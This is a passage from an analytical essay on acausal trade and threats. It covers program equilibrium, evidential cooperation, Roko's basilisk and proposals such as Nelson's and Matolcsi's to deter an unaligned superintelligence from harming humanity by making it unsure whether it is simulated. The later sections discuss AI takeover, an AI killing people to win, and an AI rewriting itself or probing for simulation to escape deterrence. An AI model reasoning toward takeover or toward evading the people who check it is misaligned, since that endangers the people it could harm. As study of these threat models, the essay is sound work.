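4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
5. The system can prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds this proof, and both cooperate.

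The proof doesn't require the two programs to look alike, so FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different systems of logic.

The proof also doesn't depend on cooperation being good for anyone, because the two actions are only labels, as Oesterheld points out on AXRP. Two programs that each defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, which the programmer has to set up to produce the right outcome.

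A real program can't search through every possible proof. Andrew Critch showed that a version of the theorem still holds if each program checks only proofs up to some length limit, as long as the limit is high enough. The two programs can use different limits. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since written out the theory of these limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about some opponents. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network.

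### Simulations that end

Running the opponent's program seems easier than proving things about it. But if Alice's program starts by running Bob's, and Bob's starts by running Alice's, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simple program that avoids this problem. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. The rest of the time, it simulates what its opponent would do against it and does the same.

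Suppose ε is 5% and two of these programs meet. Alice's program has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise, it runs Bob's, which has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs another copy of Alice's, and so on. The chance that the chain goes deeper than *n* levels is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 0.6% for 100 levels and approaches zero as *n* grows. The chain is therefore certain to end, after 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it ran, so Alice and Bob always cooperate.

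Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Alice's program gives Bob a similar incentive to cooperate. If he cooperates one percentage point more often, he loses 0.01 from his own projects, but her program also cooperates almost one point more often, which gives him almost 0.03. He gains by cooperating as long as ε is below 2/3. If he always defects, Alice gets 0.95 on average instead of 1.

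A smaller ε protects Alice better but makes the program run longer, with an average of 99 simulations if ε is 1%. Filan finds this wasteful compared with a proof. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a program which recognised another of its own kind could draw the depth of the chain at random without running the simulations.

The table shows how each program behaves, including PrudentBot, a stricter version of FairBot. PrudentBot also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system of logic, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

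| Program | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε |

Barasz and colleagues consider it a serious flaw to cooperate with something that would have cooperated anyway. Oesterheld is less sure. He imagines an opponent who sometimes submits a program that always cooperates, and at other times submits one that cooperates only with players who would have cooperated with the first program. Exploiting the unconditional cooperator can then be a mistake. Filan objects that the world contains far more inanimate objects, such as water bottles, than strategists, so an agent that treated every object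 as a possible test would waste a lot of effort. The better policy depends on how likely it is that someone chose the program strategically.

Programs built on different principles can still cooperate. AXRP gives the example of Oesterheld's program paired with one that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too". The second program can easily prove this, because the first either cooperates outright or copies the second's move.

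Simulation is harder to use with more than two players. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both of the others starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, and each of those starts as many again. If ε is below 1/2, the number can grow forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then reach almost everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. They also prove that no simulation-based programs can reach all of it without shared random numbers, which agents in separate galaxies would have trouble arranging.

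### How much can strangers know?

None of these programs needs an unusual decision theory. DiGiovanni points out that a program that reads another's code is interacting with it causally. A CDT agent choosing a program knows that her opponent's program will read hers and respond to it, so she has an ordinary reason to submit FairBot. These results are therefore about agents that are transparent to each other, which Alice and Bob are not. They show that mutual prediction need not be circular, but leave open how Alice could learn Bob's program from another galaxy.

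Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when programs know less about their opponents. In their model, each program receives a set of probabilities for what its opponent might be. If these probabilities identify the opponent exactly, the game is the usual program game. If they are the same whatever the opponent is, each player is in effect choosing an action in the original prisoner's dilemma, and both defect. In experiments between these extremes, more transparency made it possible to sustain more cooperation. It also produced more cooperation in an evolutionary model in which more successful programs spread.

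By itself, this counts against acausal trade. Agents in separate galaxies can reason about what kinds of minds are likely to exist, but that tells them much less than reading each other's code would. DiGiovanni has also come to think that equilibrium is a misleading idea in game theory, especially for acausal trade. One reason to agree is that an equilibrium only guarantees that no agent gains by being the only one to change its program, and two strangers still need a reason to pick matching programs in the first place.

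### Evidence from one's own choice

Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Oesterheld set out in 2017, assumes that the universe is enormous, perhaps infinite, and that many of its inhabitants reason somewhat as Alice does. She doesn't need to predict any of them in particular. If she decides to help distant strangers, she learns that agents who think like her tend to help. An EDT agent counts this in favour of helping, and an FDT agent may too if the similarity is close enough.

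The size of the universe makes suitable partners much more likely to exist and lets Alice act on very weak evidence. Suppose there are a million agents who want gardens, and a million besides Alice who want music, all with the same choice as before. Alice cares equally about music everywhere, so she wants to maximize the total. Suppose her decision to make gardens raises by *s* the probability that each garden-lover makes music, and by *r* the probability that each other music-lover gives up making it. She expects to gain 3,000,000*s* and to lose 1 + 1,000,000*r*.

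If *s* and *r* are both 1 in 100,000, she gains 30 and loses 11, so she should help, even though her decision is almost no evidence about what any single agent will do. But if the other music-lovers resemble her more closely than the garden-lovers do, and *r* is 1 in 10,000, her expected loss is 101 and she should make her own music. In a world this large, what she loses by diverting her own effort hardly matters, so she should help only if *s* is more than about a third of *r*. It is hard to see how anybody could measure either.

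Alice also can't do better by planning to accept help without giving any. If she reasons her way to that plan, she should expect others like her to do the same.

Another consequence is that Alice's own tastes should barely affect what she makes. She is trying to serve everyone who takes part, so she needs to know how common different values are across the universe and how much power the agents who hold them have, but her only evidence comes from one planet. Supporters sometimes suggest reducing suffering, since few moral traditions object to that in general, but human moral traditions are a very small sample.

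Causal decision theorists reject the whole argument because Alice doesn't affect anyone by making gardens. DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to EDT's advice in some cases, describes a difficulty for evidential reasoners too. In many supposed examples of acausal influence, an act is correlated with something else only because both have a common cause. Untrustworthiness, for instance, leads people both to cheat and to look shifty. But someone who already knows how trustworthy she is, and how she is reasoning, learns little more about whether she looks shifty by deciding to cheat. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

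The defence seems too strong when applied to distant strangers. It would mean that once Alice knows how she thinks, her final choice gives her no new evidence about others who think the same way. But people often don't know what they will conclude until they have finished reasoning, so when Alice finds that her reasoning favours gardens, she gains evidence about what the others will conclude. Still, the defence does show that the correlation is weaker than it looks, particularly for someone who had nearly made up her mind beforehand.

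DiGiovanni also doubts that competition favours agents who use acausal decision theories. Agents who make commitments that others can see can benefit causally, whatever decision theory they follow. Alice's gardens give her no usable resources. If the trade works, Bob makes music for her on the other side of the universe, while a neighbour who never helps strangers has more resources to compete with her at home. This is a reason to expect fewer partners like her, though she may still be right to trade, since she wants music rather than power.

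### The Demiurge's Older Brother

Agents who may meet later, unlike Alice and Bob, could also make a deal before they know of each other. *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story by Scott Alexander (Slate Star Codex, 2017; first written about five years earlier), imagines how. More than two billion years ago, an artificial superintelligence called 9-tsiak, whose goal is to maximise a variable called A, wakes up near the centre of a galaxy. It reasons that others of its kind almost certainly came first, and that any rival even a few days older will be strong enough to destroy it.

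9-tsiak simulates the oldest superintelligence in a secure part of its mind and tries to negotiate a surrender. It first threatens to build terrible weapons and wreck whatever its rival values unless the rival leaves it some space. The simulated rival, whom the narrator calls Older Brother, answers that he is frightened too. He really is the oldest, but he had no way to know that when he first woke up, and he spent his first milliseconds negotiating a surrender.

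He proposes a better arrangement, in which whichever superintelligence turns out to be stronger will protect the weaker one's values, as long as this is not too inconvenient. The two can adopt an average of their values, which the story calls a "values handshake", or the stronger one can leave the weaker one its own star system. 9-tsiak accepts, reasoning that all reasonable superintelligences will make the same commitment.

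A reader of the story noticed that the arrangement depends on diminishing returns. Suppose two superintelligences are equally likely to be the stronger, and the winner would normally take everything. If everything is worth 100 and value grows with the square root of resources, a winner who gives the loser a tenth of the resources gets about 95 and the loser gets about 32, so each can expect about 63 instead of 50. If value grows in proportion to resources, they get 90 and 10, and each can expect 50 whether or not the winner shares.

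The deal gets smaller as uncertainty shrinks. With the square-root values, a superintelligence that is 90% sure of being the stronger expects 90 without a deal and about 88.5 if the winner gives up a tenth, so it would refuse those terms. It would still agree to the winner giving up a hundredth, which raises its expected value to about 90.5. Once it is certain that it is the stronger, it would keep this promise only if it is updateless or has bound itself.

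Other readers questioned how the story portrays power. One thought that position would matter more than age, because a superintelligence would soon be able to grow only as fast as it could reach new stars. Another argued that the bargain depends on what each side can destroy. If each side can ruin nearly all of the other's stars using few resources, they might split everything evenly. If the weaker side can destroy only its own stars, it has much less to bargain with, and if it can't destroy even those quickly, it has nothing. This is more about threats than trade, since the weaker side is asking for something in return for not destroying stars.

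### Threats without a messenger

After they have agreed, Older Brother also demands that 9-tsiak spare the civilisation that will create him, in case he doesn't exist yet. When 9-tsiak objects that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage", he says that if he does exist, he will destroy every superintelligence that has not made this promise. By then, his creators will already have survived, so he would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. He answers this problem by citing Parfit's hitchhiker, and 9-tsiak gives in. It also agrees to hide its engineering from young civilisations. In the last scene, set on Earth in 2114, a man asks a superintelligence called the Demiurge why humans have never seen any sign of aliens. It answers in riddles, claiming to be responsible although it has existed for only sixty years. Readers can infer that older superintelligences hid from humanity because of promises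 like 9-tsiak's.

Older Brother is making a threat by the response test, so an agent that ignores threats could refuse. A reader objected that a superintelligence deciding what to do already exists, so its answer can't erase it. Fighting everyone who broke the rule would also take a lot of resources, and a rival that had spent its time conquering young civilisations might win. A stronger argument for the promise seems to be that 9-tsiak's own creators were once defenceless too, and 9-tsiak benefits if older superintelligences follow the same rule. But this works only if 9-tsiak's decision is tied to theirs and it is updateless enough to care about dangers it has already escaped.

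9-tsiak imagines the whole conversation, including Older Brother's threats. Older Brother would have had no leverage over 9-tsiak if it had never worked out what he might demand. This is the main difference between acausal threats and acausal trades. Both sides of a trade gain from understanding each other, so each has a reason to look for partners and be easy to predict, but the target of a threat has no such reason to look for threateners.

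Suppose Alice adopts a policy of spoiling gardens in her galaxy unless Bob makes music worth 3 to her. Spoiling the gardens would leave her worse off by 1. She can't tell Bob about the policy, so he has to think of her, guess what she wants, believe that she would carry out the threat and decide to give in. If each of these steps has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, he gives in 1 time in 16. Her expected gain is then 3/16 and her expected loss is 15/16, so the policy is bad for her. It would benefit her only if he gave in more than a quarter of the time.

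She could save money by punishing only targets who think about her and then refuse. But then Bob is safe as long as he doesn't think about her, so he would be foolish to start.

Threats and trades are both difficult here because Alice never learns whether Bob made the music, and Bob never learns whether she spoiled the gardens. Each can only predict what the other does. Alice may be tempted to skip the punishment and save the resources it would take, and if Bob can predict this, he has nothing to fear. He also has to consider every other agent who might punish him for making music, or for making gardens. Unless he has evidence that one of these two kinds of agent is much more common, their demands give him no clear reason to do anything.

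These arguments make acausal threats look much less promising than trades, but they don't rule out such threats. If Alice lost nothing by spoiling gardens, even a tiny chance that Bob would give in could make her policy worthwhile. If she could predict him accurately whether or not he thought about her, they would be in the position of the blackmailer and her target, and he would need a policy of refusing. If both understood each other well, each might still try to be the one who doesn't back down.

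### Norms instead of deals

Worrying about particular distant threateners may be an unhelpful way to think about the subject. According to acausal normalcy, a view that appeared in 2023, one-to-one deals with distant agents are inefficient, and it is better to ask what a very large number of them would agree on and do that. They could agree on norms as well as on goods to produce, and some might refuse certain kinds of trade altogether.

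On this view, the norms would probably be familiar. The main suggestion is that agents should respect each other's boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin, a family's fence and a country's border. Entering someone's home without consent would break such a norm, while ignoring this year's fashions would not. Aliens should likewise get our consent before visiting. Moral philosophers would already have been working on the problem for centuries, because they reason about what anyone in their position should do.

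Agents would find these norms by reasoning, without having to simulate anyone. The logic resembles FairBot's but is simpler, and depends on a result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement "everyone keeps the norm". Suppose everyone will keep the norm if they can prove that *x* would be true if it were provable. It follows that everyone keeps it:

1. If *x* is true, then "if *x* is provable, *x* is true" is also true.
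2. Step 1 is provable, so if *x* is provable, then "if *x* is provable, *x* is true" is provable too.
3. By assumption, if "if *x* is provable, *x* is true" is provable, then *x* is true.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, if *x* is provable, *x* is true.
5. Step 4 is itself provable.
6. By step 3, *x* is true.

The proof needs the assumption in step 3 that the agents are already disposed to keep the norm under this condition. The proof also works for any norm, including a cruel one, just as Löb's theorem works for defection. The logic can explain how agents might settle on a norm without communicating, but not why they should settle on consent. For that, the view relies on the idea that boundaries matter to almost every living thing. This idea is plausible, but the view's supporters have given more illustrations of it than arguments for it.

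Some critics also doubt that the view differs much from evidential cooperation. If it does not, it too depends on how many agents are actually correlated. Another objection is that it is unclear which version of a norm distant agents would care about. If our ancestors valued monogamy only because it limited disease, we can respect their values without practicing monogamy, but not if they valued it for its own sake.

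The most serious objection is that a weak agent would gladly accept norms that protect it from stronger ones, but an agent that knew it was the strongest would have little reason to. Few agents could be sure they were the strongest, which is why the oldest superintelligence in Alexander's story is cautious. But an agent doesn't have to be certain to ask for better terms. If stronger agents need the norms less, the norms that everyone would accept may favour them, and may protect the boundaries of the weak only where the strong give up very little by respecting them.

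## What changes if an agent might be inside a simulation?

An agent that has beaten every rival it can see may still wonder whether there are others it can't see. In a 2004 example from the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base that nobody can attack when he receives a message. It says that people on Earth have made an exact duplicate of him and put it in a replica of his base, where it is reading the same message. They will treat the duplicate well if it surrenders and torture it if it doesn't. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate, and Elga concludes that he should surrender. Rolf Nelson notes in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Nelson suspects that Elga himself would not surrender.

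The duplicate lives in an ordinary building, but a computer simulation would work just as well if the mind inside it couldn't tell the difference. An agent that can't rule out being in a simulation has to consider how the simulator would respond to its choice. This could matter most for agents that have nobody else to fear. The online essay *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that people could not punish a superintelligent AI for breaking its word. Even if that is true, someone running a simulation of the AI's whole world could punish it.

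### How likely must the simulation be?

Suppose an agent can take everything in its world, and sparing a weaker party would cost it one millionth of that. If it is in a simulation, nothing it takes there is worth anything to it, but the simulator will repay it for sparing the weaker party with real resources, worth one thousandth of everything. Let *p* be the chance that it is in such a simulation. Sparing is the better choice when

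*p* × 1/1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1/1,000,000

which means that *p* must be greater than 1 in 1,001. The result depends on how the cost compares with the reward.

| Cost of sparing | Reward from a simulator | Sparing pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | One thousandth | 1 in 1,001 |
| One millionth | One millionth | 1 in 2 |
| One millionth | One ten-millionth | 10 in 11 |
| One tenth | One thousandth | 100 in 101 |

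This reasoning doesn't need an unusual decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory can accept it while unsure whether it is in a simulation, because it only compares what its own act would cause in each case. But once it learns that it is outside any simulation, it has no further reason to spare anyone, unless it is updateless or has already committed itself to doing so.

The possibility of being in a simulation gives the agent a reason to spare the weaker party only if the simulator wants that party spared. If *p*, the chance of a simulator that rewards sparing, is 1% and there is also a 0.9% chance of one that gives the same reward for harming the weaker party, sparing is only just worthwhile. If both chances are 1%, the rewards cancel out and the agent should take everything.

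### Nelson's deterrent

Nelson had the same idea as Elga, but he wanted to deter a future AI that had escaped human control. In his version, the AI wants to turn the Earth into computer hardware to complete a long calculation. Before anyone builds such an AI, humans commit that if they end up with a friendly AI instead, they will use it to simulate hostile ones. They will let a simulated AI finish its calculation if it spares its simulated Earth, and switch it off if it doesn't.

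A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Rolf Nelson: How to deter a rogue AI* worked out when this would succeed. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of finishing if it takes the Earth and nobody is simulating it, and a 98% chance if it leaves the Earth alone. It does better to leave the Earth alone if it sees more than about a 1% chance of being in one of these simulations.

Another commenter objected that, before looking at the outside world, the AI could modify itself to be unable to understand such threats. When the humans simulated it, they would find that it had committed itself first. This would not help the AI if they switched it off anyway, but they would have to be willing to do so knowing that it could not respond. Each side is again trying to be the one that doesn't adapt, as in a commitment race.

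Nelson listed several other things that could go wrong. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. It might assume that its world was real, either because its makers were convinced that theirs was and built the assumption in, or because the AI had evolved and the assumption was useful. It might create many simulated copies of itself, or refuse to let rewards and punishments influence it. He thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying, given the stakes.

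His plan also requires an AI that cares about what happens inside a simulation. Calculating digits of pi is a convenient goal because the digits are the same inside a simulation and outside it. An AI that wants paperclips may not count simulated ones, and then nothing the simulator does inside the simulation can tempt or frighten it. One participant in the discussion, imagining herself as the target, said she would refuse even if the penalty was torture, because her simulated self would want the real one to win.

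Other agents might care about simulated outcomes, but less. In an example from the same discussion, an agent has an even chance of being real or simulated:

| | If it is real | If it is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | −10 | 10 |
| It refuses | 50 | −100 |

If simulated and real results count equally, complying is worth 0 on average and refusing is worth −25, so the agent should comply. If simulated results count only a thousandth as much as real ones, it should refuse. The two options are equally good when simulated results count about 55% as much as real ones.

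### Matolcsi's payment

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, avoids this difficulty by offering to pay the AI in the real world. (An unaligned AI is one whose goals are not those its makers intended.) His proposal works as follows:

1. Suppose humanity succeeds in building a superintelligent AI that shares its values, and goes on to control a large part of the universe. It then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. These are good enough to fool an AI that is only just able to take over its world.
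2. If a simulated AI takes over but spares the humans, it must also change its own code so that it will never harm them. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
3. The simulators give an AI that does all this 10 real planets to use as it likes, within limits such as not torturing anyone.
4. If an AI harms the humans or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, the simulators stop it. The best it can then hope for is a computer to run on.

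An unaligned AI in the real world can't tell that it is not in one of these simulations. It therefore spares the humans, changes its code and sets off to take the rest of the universe. By the time it is confident that nobody is simulating it, it can no longer go back on the deal. Sparing the Earth means giving up one planet, so 10 planets in return are enough if the AI thinks it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being in a simulation.

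The AI's reward has to come from worlds where humans succeed. Suppose humans instead asked an AI for half the universe and promised to use part of that half to simulate and reward it. If they gave back 1% of the universe, the AI would have 51%, but it could keep everything by refusing. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper on FDT, had criticised such schemes, and Matolcsi agrees that they fail.

### Can the winners afford it?

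An AI that values every planet equally will compare what it gives up in worlds where humans fail with what it receives in worlds where they succeed. If it gives up one planet in each world where humans fail, and humans succeed in one world in five, it must receive more than four planets in each world where they succeed. If they succeed in one world in 100, it must receive more than 99. Even if they succeed in only one world in a billion, a billion planets would be a tiny fraction of what they controlled there.

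The number of simulations makes no difference to such an AI, because a million simulations with a reward of 10 planets each are worth the same to it as one with a reward of 10 million planets. Soares therefore thinks the simulations add nothing, and the proposal is really a trade between worlds. Matolcsi mostly agrees, but he would still run many simulations in case the AI, like many people, tends to ignore small chances.

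A commenter suggested that a victorious AI could simulate its own early life, with no penalty for attacking humans, and run more of these simulations than the humans run of theirs. An AI deciding whether to attack would then think it less likely that humans were simulating it. But the probability that its world was real would fall in the same proportion, so it should still spare the humans. To change this, the victorious AI would have to reward its simulated selves for attacking, and offer more than the humans offer for sparing them. It has no reason to do this, because it would give up more than one planet to gain one.

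Soares's main objection is that success may be far too rare. He thinks of the other worlds as branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history splits whenever a quantum event could go more than one way. Somebody who gives humanity a 20% chance of success should not infer that it succeeds in 20% of the branches, because it may succeed in nearly all of them or in hardly any, and we don't know which. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, humanity would succeed in only one branch in about 38 billion trillion, and Soares doubts that the survivors would have enough resources to save even one star for the rest.

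Another commenter answered that a quantum accident decades ago may have decided whether a particular researcher was born. If her work lowers the risk of disaster by one in 10 billion, success must be far more likely than guessing 75 coin tosses in a row. Soares accepted that success is probably much more common if we count branches that split off 50 years ago. But those branches contain fewer of the same people, and they also have many more failed branches to spend resources on. Matolcsi doesn't mind which civilisation provides the resources. He thinks it is enough that civilisations roughly like ours sometimes succeed and remember having been unsure that they would.

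Soares had also argued that the winners would have to guess what each AI wanted, since one might like paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. But the winners can avoid guessing by choosing goals at random, in proportion to how often each goal arises, because every AI can then expect its own goal to be chosen about as often as it should be. While negotiating the terms of a bet on the dispute, Soares conceded that simulators could find examples by watching for aliens about to launch an unaligned AI. He still thinks that people saved this way would owe their rescue mostly to the generosity of strangers.

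It is also unclear whether the winners would want to honor the trade. Wei Dai pointed out that nobody alive today can bind them, and compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that a child who had promised only one part in 100 million would probably keep his word. Wei Dai wasn't persuaded, because people who think that twice the resources can do twice as much good would still mind losing that fraction. Matolcsi concedes that the trade is bad by their standards, but he wants to make it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

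Finally, an AI that spares humans may give up more than a planet, because it could expand faster by covering the Earth with factories. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one part in 100 million of the universe it could reach. A reward of one ten-millionth would make up for this if the chance that the AI was in a simulation was above 1 in 11. He doesn't think any feasible reward would stop an AI from killing many people during its takeover if that made it more likely to win.

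### A threat or an offer?

Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* addresses a harsher version of the scheme directly to the AI. Turchin warns the AI that it may be in a simulation testing whether it is kind to humans, and that it will go to its own "personal hell" if it fails. He thinks kindness would use less than 0.1% of the AI's resources, and adds that preserving humans might take less computing power than working out whether the message is true.

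| | If the AI spares humans | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Matolcsi | It gets 10 planets | It gets a computer to run on |
| Nelson | It finishes its calculation | The simulators switch it off |
| Turchin | It carries on | It gets something worse than never having existed |

Turchin's version is a threat, since nobody would build such a hell except to influence AIs or to enjoy their suffering. Matolcsi's is an offer, at least to an AI that wants paperclips, because the AI would have had no planets without the simulation.

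Nelson's version could be a threat or an offer, depending on what would otherwise have happened. If nobody would have run the simulation except to influence the AI, then being switched off leaves the AI no worse off, and the chance to finish its calculation is an offer. If historians were going to run the simulation anyway and let the AI finish, switching it off for harming humans is a threat, even though the AI sees exactly the same world and faces the same consequences. If they would have switched it off in any case to save electricity, letting it finish is an offer again. The AI can't find out from inside the simulation which of these is true, so it can't decide what to do by following a policy of ignoring threats.

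The plan also depends on what the AI wants. If an AI cared only about its own survival, Matolcsi would guarantee that it survived if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, give it a 50% chance if it only spared the humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it did neither. He keeps the last chance above zero partly so that the AI never has reason to regret its creation, and partly so that the scheme won't count as a threat. But if the AI cares about how its copies fare on average, creating copies that will probably die makes things worse for it. In that case, Soares regards the plan as a threat and thinks a sensible AI would ignore it.

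### Roko's basilisk

The best-known supposed threat of this kind is aimed at people. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known they could help create it and had not done all they could. The prospect of punishment would have given them a reason to help. If they had died in the meantime, it could punish simulations of them. Only people who had thought about this possibility could respond to it, so reading about it would put them at risk. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary creature that kills anyone who looks at it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years, which made it famous. He later said he had not thought the argument was correct.

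The argument needs at least five assumptions:

1. The AI will exist and will be able to simulate a particular person accurately, perhaps long after their death.
2. The person cares what happens to the simulation, or can't rule out being it.
3. The AI will carry out the punishment even though it already exists and can gain nothing more from that person.
4. The person can predict the AI well enough for its actual policy to affect what they do.
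5. No other agent is about as likely to punish them for helping.

An updateless AI might satisfy the third assumption, much as an updateless hitchhiker pays the driver after reaching the city. The fourth is much harder to satisfy. Suppose the AI would gain 100 units of utility if a person helped it and lose 1 unit if it punished them, and the person has a 1% chance of helping without the threat. A policy of punishing people who don't help is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by at least about one percentage point. But the people who worried about the basilisk in 2010 were reacting to a post on a website, which would have been the same whatever the AI eventually did. The AI would therefore gain almost nothing from the policy, and could avoid the loss from punishing people by not adopting it.

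Someone who ignores all such threats doesn't need to estimate any of this. No policy the AI adopts can make them more likely to help, so an AI that understands them would spend resources on the punishment and gain nothing. The same reasoning applies to the mechanical blackmail case, although there the blackmailer can communicate the threat directly and the AI can't.

Refusing to give in may not protect a person from punishment. If punishment took almost none of the AI's resources, it might punish everyone who refused just to slightly influence a few people who would give in. A person may also be wrong about how firmly they would refuse. And the AI could commit to punishing people whether or not they respond, although people who could not see this commitment would have no reason to act on it.

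On the fifth assumption, defenders of the argument suggest that AIs without human values would all like to exist and might form a coalition to make the same demand. But helping one of them into existence makes the others less likely to exist, so they are rivals at least as much as allies. Giving in to the greediest would also encourage the rest to make threats. Because nobody knows which agents the future will contain, it is hard to rule the basilisk out completely, but a frightened person also cannot know whose orders to follow.

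### Simulators that choose their worlds

One reader of the novel *planecrash* took from it a different idea, that simulators influence worlds by running only those they find acceptable, without rewarding or punishing anybody. The reader thought the choosiest simulators would then have the most influence, and that these would probably be negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering.

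Suppose a god wants her world to exist in as many copies as possible. Three simulators could each run it 100 times. The first will run anything, the second refuses worlds with a Hell, and the third refuses worlds with any suffering at all. If the god keeps Hell, she gets 100 copies. If she closes it, she gets 200, so the second simulator changes her world while the first has no effect on it. She could get 300 by abolishing all suffering, but if that made each copy worth half as much to her, they would be worth only as much as 150. She would therefore close Hell but allow other suffering, and the third simulator's stricter condition would achieve nothing.

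A simulator that leaves out worlds it dislikes is not threatening anyone, since it would do the same even if nobody could respond. An agent that ignores threats might therefore still take the simulator's preferences into account. But a simulator that is willing to run a world with a Hell, and only pretends to object, is in the same position as Nethys. The gods could investigate Keltham before giving in to him, but nobody inside a simulation can investigate the simulator.

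Simulators may also want opposite things. A fourth simulator might run the world 100 times, but only if the world had a Hell, perhaps because that simulator thinks the wicked deserve one. Closing Hell would then gain the god 100 copies and lose her 100 others. If the fourth simulator would run the world 1,000 times, she should keep Hell open. It is no choosier than the second simulator, but it can run more copies because it has more computers. Likewise, if the simulator that accepts anything would run a million copies, an extra 100 would hardly matter to her.

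She has no way to learn these numbers. It is hard even to guess them from what kinds of minds are likely to build simulations, because she has seen only one world, and in an infinite universe it isn't even clear how to count copies. Matolcsi faces the same difficulty, and answers that the descendants of a successful humanity are the most likely to simulate the Earth. That seems reasonable for a simulation of human history, but it would not help a god guess what simulators in general want.

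The idea also should not influence an agent that cares only about what happens outside simulations, or one that doesn't care how many copies of its world exist. Many people are probably in the second group. They want their own world to go well, and would not accept a worse life in exchange for a million copies of their world that they could never encounter.

Anyone in a world that already contains terrible suffering has another reason to doubt that the choosiest simulators have much power over it. Simulators that ran only worlds without suffering could not be running this one. The choosiest simulators could still have some influence if they judged a world by its whole history and accepted a bad beginning for the sake of a good ending. But the inhabitants would have to guess how good the ending had to be, and most of them would want to stop the suffering anyway.
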